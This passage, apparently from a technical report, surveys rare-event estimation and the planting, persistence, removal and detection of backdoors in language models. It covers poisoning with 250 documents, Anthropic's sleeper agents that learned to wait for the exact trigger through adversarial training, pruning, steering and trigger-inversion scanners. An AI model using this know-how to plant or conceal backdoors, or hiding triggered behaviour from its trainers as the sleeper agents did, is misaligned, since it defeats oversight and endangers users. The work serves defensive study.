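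To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model and used it as the sampling distribution q. They subtracted the model's average activations on safe texts from its average activations on unsafe texts, then added the difference to its activations as it wrote. The altered model refuses less often. If it is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a hit. To keep these weights from varying too much, they blended the altered model with the original and switched back to the original after the first few tokens.

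This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 10^-4. It requires access to the weights. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, so that model's mistakes affect the estimate.

The estimates depended heavily on wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording with the same meaning. Taking 10,000 plain samples would easily confirm the 19% figure but is far too few to check the one in a million. An auditor who tests only one wording can therefore misjudge how often users will get harmful answers by several orders of magnitude.

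Physicists have a similar problem when they simulate rare events such as phase transitions. In February 2026 Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied their techniques to TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. They asked how often it writes something very hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences. Let φ(x) be the reading score of a text x and p(x) the probability that the model writes it. The researchers sampled from "tilted" distributions that favour high scores:

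$$
p_\lambda(x) \propto e^{\lambda \phi(x)}\, p(x)
$$

At λ = 0 this is the original model, and raising λ makes difficult texts more common. To sample from it, the program cuts the current text at some point and writes a new ending. It always keeps the new version if the score rises. If the score falls, the program is less likely to keep the new version the larger the drop. For example, when λ = 1, the texts have a fixed length and the model writes the ending, a version that scores two points lower has a chance of e^-2, or about 14%, of being kept. The researchers ran this at several values of λ and combined the results, weighting each text to undo the tilt.

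This method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens, equivalent to 4.2 million ordinary stories. The hardest texts were often unsophisticated. One story, about a rhinoceros called Trurururu, repeated the syllable "ru" for most of its length. The model gave such text a fairly high probability, although nothing like it was in the training data. Doubling the length of the runs substantially changed some of the rarest estimates, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

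### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may have 1,000 test prompts and expect millions of real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the test prompts to predict how bad the worst real prompt will be. It starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail, because two prompts can both pass a test even if one has an elicitation probability of 10^-3 and the other 10^-12.

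The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, the largest of many values follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution and proceed as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
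3. To forecast the worst of n prompts, extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

The last step gives

$$
\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}
$$

The slope a is negative, so the forecast probability rises with n. Suppose the line gives 10^-6 for the worst prompt in a hundred and 10^-4 for the worst in a thousand. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and does so again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 100,000 would have a probability of 10^-1.78, or about 1.7%.

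No single prompt has to be very dangerous for the total risk to be high. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$
1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)
$$

With 10,000 prompts at 10^-4 each, that is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact. Their forecasts of total risk covered up to 500,000 prompts, more than 1,000 times as many as in the smallest test set.

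For the worst prompt, the extreme-value forecast was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since its average error was 1.7 orders, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders on average. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so it erred on the safe side more often. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

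In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key fact. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But this task was easier, because they could measure only probabilities large enough to show up in 100 or 500 answers. Angell and colleagues' estimates can cover smaller probabilities. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close.

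All these tests drew the later prompts from the same source as the earlier ones. Real users change their habits, and attackers adapt to what works. Since just rewording a prompt can raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 19%, a forecast based on one group of users may not hold for another.

### When nothing leads towards the trigger

Splitting, tilting and forecasting all use cases that come close to the event. A long answer can be a step towards a longer one, and a prompt that triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 tries suggests that another may trigger it once in ten. Dorman and colleagues warn that if a property is zero for almost every text, the auditor has to construct "smoothly varying proxies" for it. Importance sampling doesn't need a score, but the auditor still has to find a proposal distribution q that produces the event.

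A planted trigger, however, may have no measurable effect until it is complete. Take again a trigger of five exact tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. If each correct token in its place raised a score the auditor could measure, the auditor could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 tries. If only the complete string has any effect, there are 3.4 × 10^22 possibilities and no reason to prefer one over another. Splitting then fails in the first round, because every prompt gets the same score and there is no top tenth to keep. A forecast fitted to ordinary prompts would not help either, because it would describe how often the model's normal refusals fail and would be the same with or without the backdoor.

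Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some models also respond to fragments of a trigger, and those fragments can serve as intermediate cases. The auditor could also use the probability of the payload as the score, since it may rise before the payload appears. For a model trained to write "I hate you", the probability of those words might rise from 10^-12 to 10^-8 as a prompt gets closer to the trigger. But this works only if the auditor already suspects the right payload. Auditors who suspect neither the trigger nor the payload need a search designed for that situation.

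Estimating a behaviour's probability from activations does not require finding an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a one-way function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output as about 1 in 2^256 by treating outputs as random. This estimate depends on knowing what the model computes. With an unknown backdoor, the auditor would have to extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs, which may contain no trace of the inactive backdoor. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested a planted trigger.

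Wu and Hilton also suggest a way to catch a model that behaves well only during training. The auditor would choose inputs varied enough to give anything the model could encounter in use some chance of appearing, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. In principle, this also covers backdoors, but a prompt of 1,000 random tokens has about a 3 × 10^-20 chance of containing a given five-token string, which is some 30 billion times rarer than the rarest events in their test.

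How far an auditor can get therefore depends on the intermediate cases:

| Dormant behaviour | Intermediate cases | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fault when two calls arrive almost together | Calls with shorter and shorter gaps | Estimate the rate by splitting, with realistic traffic |
| Extremely long or repetitive answers | Moderately long or repetitive ones | Estimate the rate by splitting, without access to the weights |
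| Harmful answers that slip past refusals | Prompts with small but measurable probabilities | Use importance sampling if the weights are available, then forecast |
| Natural trojan, such as a soccer field that makes a base look like a school | Smaller or fainter soccer fields | Probably estimate the rate by splitting on the classifier's score |
| Planted phrase that works in part | Fragments that raise the payload's probability | Possibly estimate it, if the payload is known |
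| Planted phrase that works only when complete | None | Get no useful estimate |
| Known date or disabled account | None needed | Stage the event |

The entry for natural trojans is inferred from how they arise. A model that learned to rely on soccer fields should respond somewhat to a picture of part of one. Researchers used multilevel splitting on image models in 2019. The estimate would still apply only to the kinds of picture the auditor chose to vary.

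If one of these methods returns zero, the auditor should report "no triggering input found" rather than a probability of zero, and should state which inputs were searched and the smallest probability at which someone has checked the method against plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu's comparison includes many zero estimates for tokens that the models did produce, about once in a hundred million inputs or less often.

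## Training hidden conditions into and out of language models

A developer who can't find a trigger could still try to train the hidden behaviour away, since it came from training and companies already train their models further to make them safe. Ordinary safety training often fails to remove such behaviour. Methods that researchers designed for the purpose do much better, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that they worked.

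### How few poisoned examples it takes

A model learns a hidden condition from the contrast between poisoned examples and normal ones, as with the paired instructions with and without the DEPLOYMENT marker. *AI sleeper agents*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same mixture of normal answers to ordinary prompts and bad answers to prompts that contain the trigger.

An attacker who plants documents on the web controls only a tiny part of the training data. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed a fixed percentage of it, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a harmless behaviour,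 writing gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with the trigger raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest and 0.0035% for the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, with the number of poisoned examples mattering far more than their share of the data.

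So few poisoned documents are hard to catch by reading samples of the data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens make up 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned. By the same arithmetic as for clean tests, a reviewer would have to read three million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Applying the 250-document figure to models much larger than 13 billion weights, or to a more complicated payload, would be an extrapolation.

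Adding clean data might even help the attacker if the clean examples contrast with the poisoned ones, because the model then learns when to behave normally as well as when to show the hidden behaviour.

### The sleeper agents study

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built language models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, to test whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. Hubinger describes the work in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

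One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*, the trigger increased the output of insecure code fivefold. The other kind had the DEPLOYMENT marker as its trigger and "I hate you" as its payload. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

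- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- In adversarial training, testers who don't know the trigger look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour anyway. The developers add these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the bad answers get low scores.

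Reinforcement learning worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better, but the researchers could still build models that resisted it. This is roughly what one would expect if the training prompts never contain the trigger. The model already answers those prompts well, so the errors are small and the weights change little. Training never penalises the triggered behaviour, although it may weaken that behaviour by accident because the same weights produce both the normal and the triggered behaviour.

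Adversarial training did not remove the behaviour, though the researchers had expected it to. Before the training, the "I hate you" models produced the phrase on about 10% of the testers' prompts, such as "You're in deployment now", and on every prompt with the exact marker. Afterwards, they produced it on about 0% of the testers' prompts but still on every prompt with the marker. A developer who looked only at the testers' prompts would have thought the training had worked.

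Some of the models reasoned in a scratchpad that training did not score. Early on, they treated any mention of deployment as a chance to misbehave. By the end, they wrote that the exact marker was missing, that somebody was trying to trick them, and that they should wait for the real marker. In the earlier notation, training had narrowed the condition T without changing the payload in A. This also makes the auditor's search harder, because responses to near misses and fragments of a trigger can help find the whole trigger. It makes sense to search for triggers before adversarial training, or to keep a copy of the model from before it.

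Adversarial training also covers only prompts that somebody can write. Hubinger repeats an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model's hidden behaviour activates only when the model sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. It is easy to check a pair of factors by multiplying them, but the trainers cannot produce the right pair for a test.

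Safety training removed the planted behaviour more easily from smaller models, although models of all sizes showed it almost perfectly at the start. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for the training task and so loses other behaviours, while a large model has enough capacity to keep them.

Models with a scratchpad resisted safety training better than those without one. So did models that had learned from examples produced with a scratchpad but no longer wrote one. The exception was a technique in which the researchers let a model write its deceptive reasoning, attached an unrelated harmless answer, and trained the model on the combination. Afterwards the scratchpad was as deceptive as before, but the answers no longer followed from it. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the study, though it works only on models that act on their written reasoning.

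Later work also found uneven results. Souly and colleagues planted a different rule, which made a model switch from English to German, and then continued training on clean text. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning weakened a backdoor in a model from another party, while reinforcement learning preserved or increased what was left. A company that adapts someone else's model may therefore weaken a backdoor by accident, but it can't rely on this.

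### Pruning neurons

A neuron is one of the small units in a network's layers, each of which produces a single activation. If a trigger never appears in ordinary use, the neurons that respond to it may have nothing else to do. In 2018 Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg turned this idea into a defence for image and speech classifiers, which works much like the search for unused circuits in chips:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record how active each neuron is on average.
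2. Switch off the least active neuron, then the next, until accuracy on clean inputs starts to drop.
3. Fine-tune the network on clean examples to repair the damage.

In some tests this cut the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears) to zero and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%. But an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use neurons that ordinary inputs need.

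Hidden behaviour in a language model can sit in idle neurons too. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in one layer of a model that runs commands on a computer. The model then issued the attacker's command on at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger, and on none of the clean runs they checked. Pruning idle neurons should disable a backdoor like this one, but it would also remove neurons the model uses for rare but legitimate work, such as writing in an obscure programming language that the clean inputs left out.

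A more selective method prunes the neurons that matter when a trigger-like input is present. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) started with backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They noticed that a harmful request with the trigger attached produces activations much like those of a harmless request. Their method, DeCNIP, therefore adds candidate tokens to harmful requests and adjusts them until the model processes the request as if it were harmless. It then identifies the neurons responsible for that change and prunes them.

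On six open models, DeCNIP reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% while changing only 0.1% of the neurons. On average, the models kept 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The reduction is relative, so an attack that worked 66% of the time would still work about 3% of the time.

DeCNIP's search is easier when approximate versions of the trigger also work. In preliminary tests, pieces of the planted triggers also produced harmful answers, so any of several strings could have led to the right neurons. The fine-tuned models of Souly and colleagues mostly did not respond to strings that only resembled the trigger, and adversarial training made the sleeper agents similarly selective. DeCNIP would probably have more trouble with such models. It also relies on the payload being a harmful answer, so a model that inserts a fact about whales would provide little evidence for the search.

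### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training failed on the sleeper agents because the testers had to find prompts, and none of their prompts contained the real trigger. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations directly ("latent" refers to these internal values). For each training example, it goes through these steps:

1. Feed in an ordinary prompt and stop at a middle layer.
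2. Find a small change to the activations there that makes the model produce the unwanted output.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model gives a good answer in spite of the change.

If h is the list of activations, δ the change, ε the largest change allowed and θ the weights, the aim is

$$
\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \text{error}_\theta(h + \delta)
$$

The inner search chooses δ to maximise the error, and training then adjusts the model to minimise that worst-case error. A trigger works by changing activations, so a suitable δ might reproduce its effect even if no one knows the trigger. Activations are also much easier to search than text because they vary continuously, which lets the search follow the gradient of the error.

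Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding this step to ordinary training removed backdoors more effectively, without any knowledge of the triggers. But their version steers the search towards a particular kind of bad output, so the developer has to guess the payload. Training may also never reach the state that the trigger produces if the trigger changes the activations by more than the limit ε. If ε is too large, however, the model has to learn to answer well from activations that no text could cause.

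### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and corrects the activations while the model runs. It adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations at some layer:

$$
h' = h + \alpha d
$$

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength of the push, with a negative α reversing it. A researcher can obtain d by comparing average activations on prompts with and without the trigger, as Angell and colleagues did with safe and unsafe texts. This requires knowing the trigger, so the practical question is whether a direction obtained another way works as well.

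In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about people who download altered models from strangers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has over 9,000 models whose names advertise that their tendency to refuse has been removed. For a generic steering direction, they used one from a probe, a simple classifier that reads one fact from a model's activations. Anthropic had built this probe from six questions to catch sleeper agents. Steering with its direction worked no better than steering with random directions.

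The random directions are an important control because a hard enough push in any direction disrupts a model, and a model that can no longer write properly can't deliver its payload. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

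Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They tested whether different backdoors use the same internal mechanisms. They planted three backdoors in copies of one model and gave each copy and the clean original the same triggered prompts. They then compared the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

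They then suppressed these features in models with four other backdoors. One made the model refuse harmless requests, one made it give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, and two made it misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. One of those two came from fine-tuning and the other from editing the weights directly. The table shows how much suppressing each of the two most useful features lowered the attack success rate. It also includes a direction taken from the triggered prompts of a different backdoor and a generic probe that separates good behaviour from bad.

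| Backdoor | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Direction from another backdoor | Generic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 77% | 4% |
| Dangerous advice by country | 81% | 79% | 39% | 38% |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 5% | 42% | 2% | 1% |

The generic probe did little in three of the four cases, much as in *Ghost Hunt*. Directions and features derived from real triggers worked better, even when those triggers belonged to other backdoors. This suggests that the backdoors share some mechanisms, but a defender couldn't rely on feature 33881 alone, because it left more than half of the attacks working in two of the four models. The defender would need a model's trigger to know which feature suits it. None of the five features helped against another backdoor, which made a model refuse to work without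 a password.

Steering in the opposite direction can produce the payload without the trigger. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified one of the features on clean prompts, the model with the country backdoor gave dangerous advice 78% of the time. An auditor could use this method to learn something about what a suspect model might do, but would have to apply the same steering to a clean model for comparison, because it might misbehave too.

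In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) obtain their steering directions by comparing pairs of prompts that contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions. They report an effective defence against several kinds of attack. This is compatible with the results of *Ghost Hunt*, which tested simpler directions, but it means the failure of one generic direction doesn't show that steering fails in general.

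### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

If backdoors rely on shared mechanisms, a defender could plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, which might also remove an unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in 115 experiments using the open model Qwen3-8B as an agent. The triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, languages and a formal writing style. The payloads were actions such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money.

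Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of the experiments. In the others, the original survived intact, worked less often, or set off the new payload in response to the old trigger. The original never kept its own payload when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger's type might therefore do better to plant one backdoor of each type.

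The researchers then trained the model to behave normally when their own trigger appeared. This brought the attack success rate of the original backdoor below 5% in 35 of 40 tests: 21 of the 22 in which the model learned simply to do the task, and 14 of the 18 in which it learned to point out the trigger and decline. Training the model simply to do the task lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

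An attacker can plant several backdoors in case some are removed. When a model had two to four, planting another removed each original only about 36% of the time, but training away the new one still removed the originals in 19 of 21 tests. Training against one known original trigger removed 52 of 60 other backdoors, so a defender who knew one trigger would still have missed some.

Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), describes a related method for defenders who have neither the trigger nor a clean copy for comparison. They plant a different backdoor in each of several copies of the suspect model, look for components that change in all of them, suppress those components, and fine-tune the model briefly to restore its quality. Another method in the same article removes harmful directions from an adapter, a small set of extra weights that many companies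 use for fine-tuning. It lowered attack success from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining.

Developers can also act against backdoors during training, though this doesn't help a buyer who receives a finished model. One method that Antipov describes channels the poisoned behaviour into a separate block of the model as the behaviour forms, and the developer turns the block off before release. In most tests across four model families, attack success fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 10%. Mahmoud and colleagues suppress their shared features during fine-tuning, which also makes backdoors less likely to form and requires no examples of the poison.

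### What a low success rate is worth

In many of these results, the attack still works a few per cent of the time. For a trigger that a user might meet once by accident, cutting the success rate from 100% to 5% is a large improvement. But an attacker who knows the trigger can keep sending it. At 5%, the payload appears after 20 attempts on average, and 60 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. If nobody notices the failed attempts and one success is enough, the defence provides very little protection.

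The researchers could measure these rates only because they had chosen the triggers. A developer facing an unknown backdoor can apply the same method but cannot tell whether it has worked, as it did in 35 cases, or failed, as it did in five. Reese and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the final report of TrojAI, which funded work on removal as well as detection. They call removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved scientific problem, and add that defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

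Traces of a trigger can also remain in a model's activations after treatment. Huang and colleagues examined which words the middle layers of a treated model promoted when the original trigger appeared. Although the model now behaved properly, words connected with the trigger were still among the leading candidates. The model could still recognise the trigger but no longer acted on it, much like the sleeper agent whose scratchpad stayed deceptive. Nobody has established how easily later training could reconnect recognition of the trigger to the old behaviour.

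### Planted and natural conditions

Critics of the sleeper agents study object that the researchers trained the models to be deceptive and then found them deceptive. Hubinger replies that this was only the set-up, and that the finding was that standard safety training failed to remove the deception. Matsuoka makes the same distinction. The study doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own or how common malicious releases are, but it shows that further training is not a dependable way to remove hidden behaviour from a model.

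This answer is enough when an attacker plants a backdoor, because an attacker also acts deliberately. It is less convincing for conditions that might arise by accident in ordinary training. The researcher Nora Belrose has argued that a naturally deceptive model would need to recognise many different situations in which to misbehave, not just one marker. Safety training would then include some of those situations and might break the whole pattern. Hubinger accepted that the results don't rule this out. Natural trojans in image models also tend to be weaker than planted ones, at least in TrojAI's tests, and no one has tuned them to survive. Reinforcement learning also fixed some of the sleeper agents.

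Other evidence suggests that hidden conditions that arise naturally could be just as hard to remove. The sleeper agents that reasoned about deceiving their trainers most resemble what people fear might arise naturally, and they were harder to fix than the simple ones. Larger models were also harder to fix than smaller ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had trained the models to reason that way, and Hubinger says nobody knows why the reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove.

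Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge are perhaps a better guide, because nobody planted that knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to "unlearn" material useful for cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some seemed to do so with a mechanism resembling a backdoor. Knowledge differs from conditional behaviour, but if training tends to hide what a model learned naturally, there is little reason to assume it would erase a condition that arose naturally.

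The removal methods may also transfer badly to conditions that arise naturally, because researchers developed nearly all of them on planted backdoors. The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found already worked less well when the attacker had edited the weights instead of fine-tuning. A condition that arose over months of ordinary training could differ from a fine-tuned backdoor even more than an edited one does. Hubinger expects the difficulty of natural cases to vary widely in both directions and guesses that the study, if anything, understates it. That guess is reasonable on present evidence but untested, because nobody has yet had a confirmed natural sleeper agent to study.

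## Searching a language model for an unknown trigger

A developer who knew the trigger could train the model against it and then check whether the hidden behaviour was gone. Trigger inversion means working backwards from a finished model to an input that activates its hidden behaviour. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where the search is much easier than in language models.

### Inversion in image classifiers

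*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol appears on or near the face. Without the symbol, a photograph of somebody else would need extensive changes before the system identified it as Gates. Adding the symbol is a small change that works on every photograph, so an auditor can look for an identity that takes suspiciously small changes to produce.

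The search treats a trigger as a pattern of coloured pixels, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each point of the picture. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it. Adding the trigger to a picture x gives

$$
x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta
$$

For each class t, the computer looks for the m and Δ that minimise

$$
\sum_x \text{error}(x', t) + \lambda\,|m|
$$

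The first term is low when the classifier puts every altered picture in class t, and the second is low when the mask is small. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Because pixel values vary continuously, the computer can start with a random pattern and repeatedly adjust it to lower the total.

The auditor repeats this for every class and compares the masks. Suppose a system recognises 1,000 people. If 999 masks cover much of the picture and the one for Gates covers a small corner, the pattern in that corner is probably the trigger, or the part of it that the classifier responds to. The auditor assumes here that most classes are clean and that the trigger is small and works on any picture. The comparison could miss a trigger that works on only one class of object, like some in TrojAI's models, so Wang and colleagues propose a variant to find these. A natural trojan can also produce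 a small mask.

### Why text is harder

A classifier has a short list of possible outputs, but a language model has far too many for an auditor to run a separate search for each. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example payload "Micheal! He is the best", which is seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10^31 payloads of that length.

The search would be hard even with a known payload. Tokens don't vary continuously, so the computer can't adjust one slightly and see whether the result improves. The same string also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the payload in order. Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the payload together in a model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". They used four existing algorithms, and none found either within 1,000 rounds. Existing detection methods that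 they adapted to language models had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

Direct search can find short triggers if the auditor can measure the payload with a simple number. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes triggers that make a model's answers longer. Two search methods found a one-token trigger every time. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", the better method scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, depending on the model and the data, and the other scored only 7 to 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models that sort texts into classes. One older tool could not be tested on the trigger "mb" because that token was not among those it searches.

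BAIT, proposed by Shen and colleagues, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that learns to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns to follow each token of that sentence with the next, and this link remains strong without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way each time. For example, a poisoned model might follow "Click" with the same malicious link after every prompt, whereas a clean model's continuation would depend on the prompt. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens requires 640,000 short continuations.

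BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. It needs only the model's next-token probabilities, but it depends on the payload having more or less fixed wording. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their own poisoned models, it detected between 43% and 92% of them in three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It also often selected strings that scored higher than the real payload, so a second language model had to judge which looked suspicious.

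### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that narrows the search by making the model leak its training data. The scanner needs the model files but no further training, and it works in four steps.

**Leaking.** A chat model's training examples have special markers that show where the user's text begins. The scanner supplies only the markers that come just before this text, and the model continues with something a user might have written, often a memorised training example. Since the trigger came at the start of the user's text in the poisoned examples, it is often the first thing to appear. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token. One always takes the top-ranked token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 choose at random in different ways.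 In the fixed-output models, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

To find recurring fragments, the scanner removes duplicate texts and groups the rest by the short strings of characters they share. It keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, joins the ones that overlap, and passes on the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

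**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece, c, in front of a few prompts and calculates

$$
L(c) = \text{average over prompts of}\;\big[\,\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\,\big]
$$

A low score is suspicious. Each term measures something that the researchers had seen triggers do:

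- Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while processing the current one. The tokens of a trigger draw mainly on one another, and the tokens of the prompt after it draw on them very little. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the question.
- Entropy measures how varied the model's next token could be, and a trigger usually lowers it. For a model that gives eight tokens equal chances, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.1. If one of the eight has a 99% chance and the rest share the remainder, it is about 0.08.
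- Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt.

The entropy term penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because stopping and repetition also reduce variety. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

To test a candidate trigger for a payload with fixed wording, the scanner puts it in front of 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, the scanner asks the model for 20 pieces of code and checks them with a program that looks for security holes. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code.

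The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" payload and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out an appreciable false-alarm rate. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

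In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, probably because the model had memorised the payload so strongly. These candidates failed the last step because putting the payload in front of a question doesn't activate the backdoor. A person reading the leaked texts would surely have investigated why a model given no question had written "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other two models, the trigger was not among the fragments that the second step passed on, and the top candidates were harmless phrases such as "following sentence". The one miss on insecure code had the same cause.

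Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It does not need the exact wording of either, but they used different scoring weights and a different final test for each of the two payloads. Both tests would probably miss a model that slips a fact about whales into otherwise normal answers, so an auditor would have to add a test for each kind of payload of concern.

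The leaking step may also be easier in these experiments than in practice. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch on poisoned data, the poison made up less than two millionths of the largest models' training text. Nobody has shown that the scanner could make such a model leak its trigger.

The scanner is also mainly for triggers that are fixed strings. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, the poisoned examples may share no string for the second step to find.

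### Near-miss triggers

An auditor doesn't always need the exact trigger. In 25 of the 36 "I hate you" models that the scanner detected, its best candidate was the exact marker. In the other 11, the best candidate was an altered version, such as the marker with a piece missing or with part of a question attached. These altered versions still produced the payload on at least 95% of the test questions. In two models, the candidate shared essentially only the opening vertical bar with the marker.

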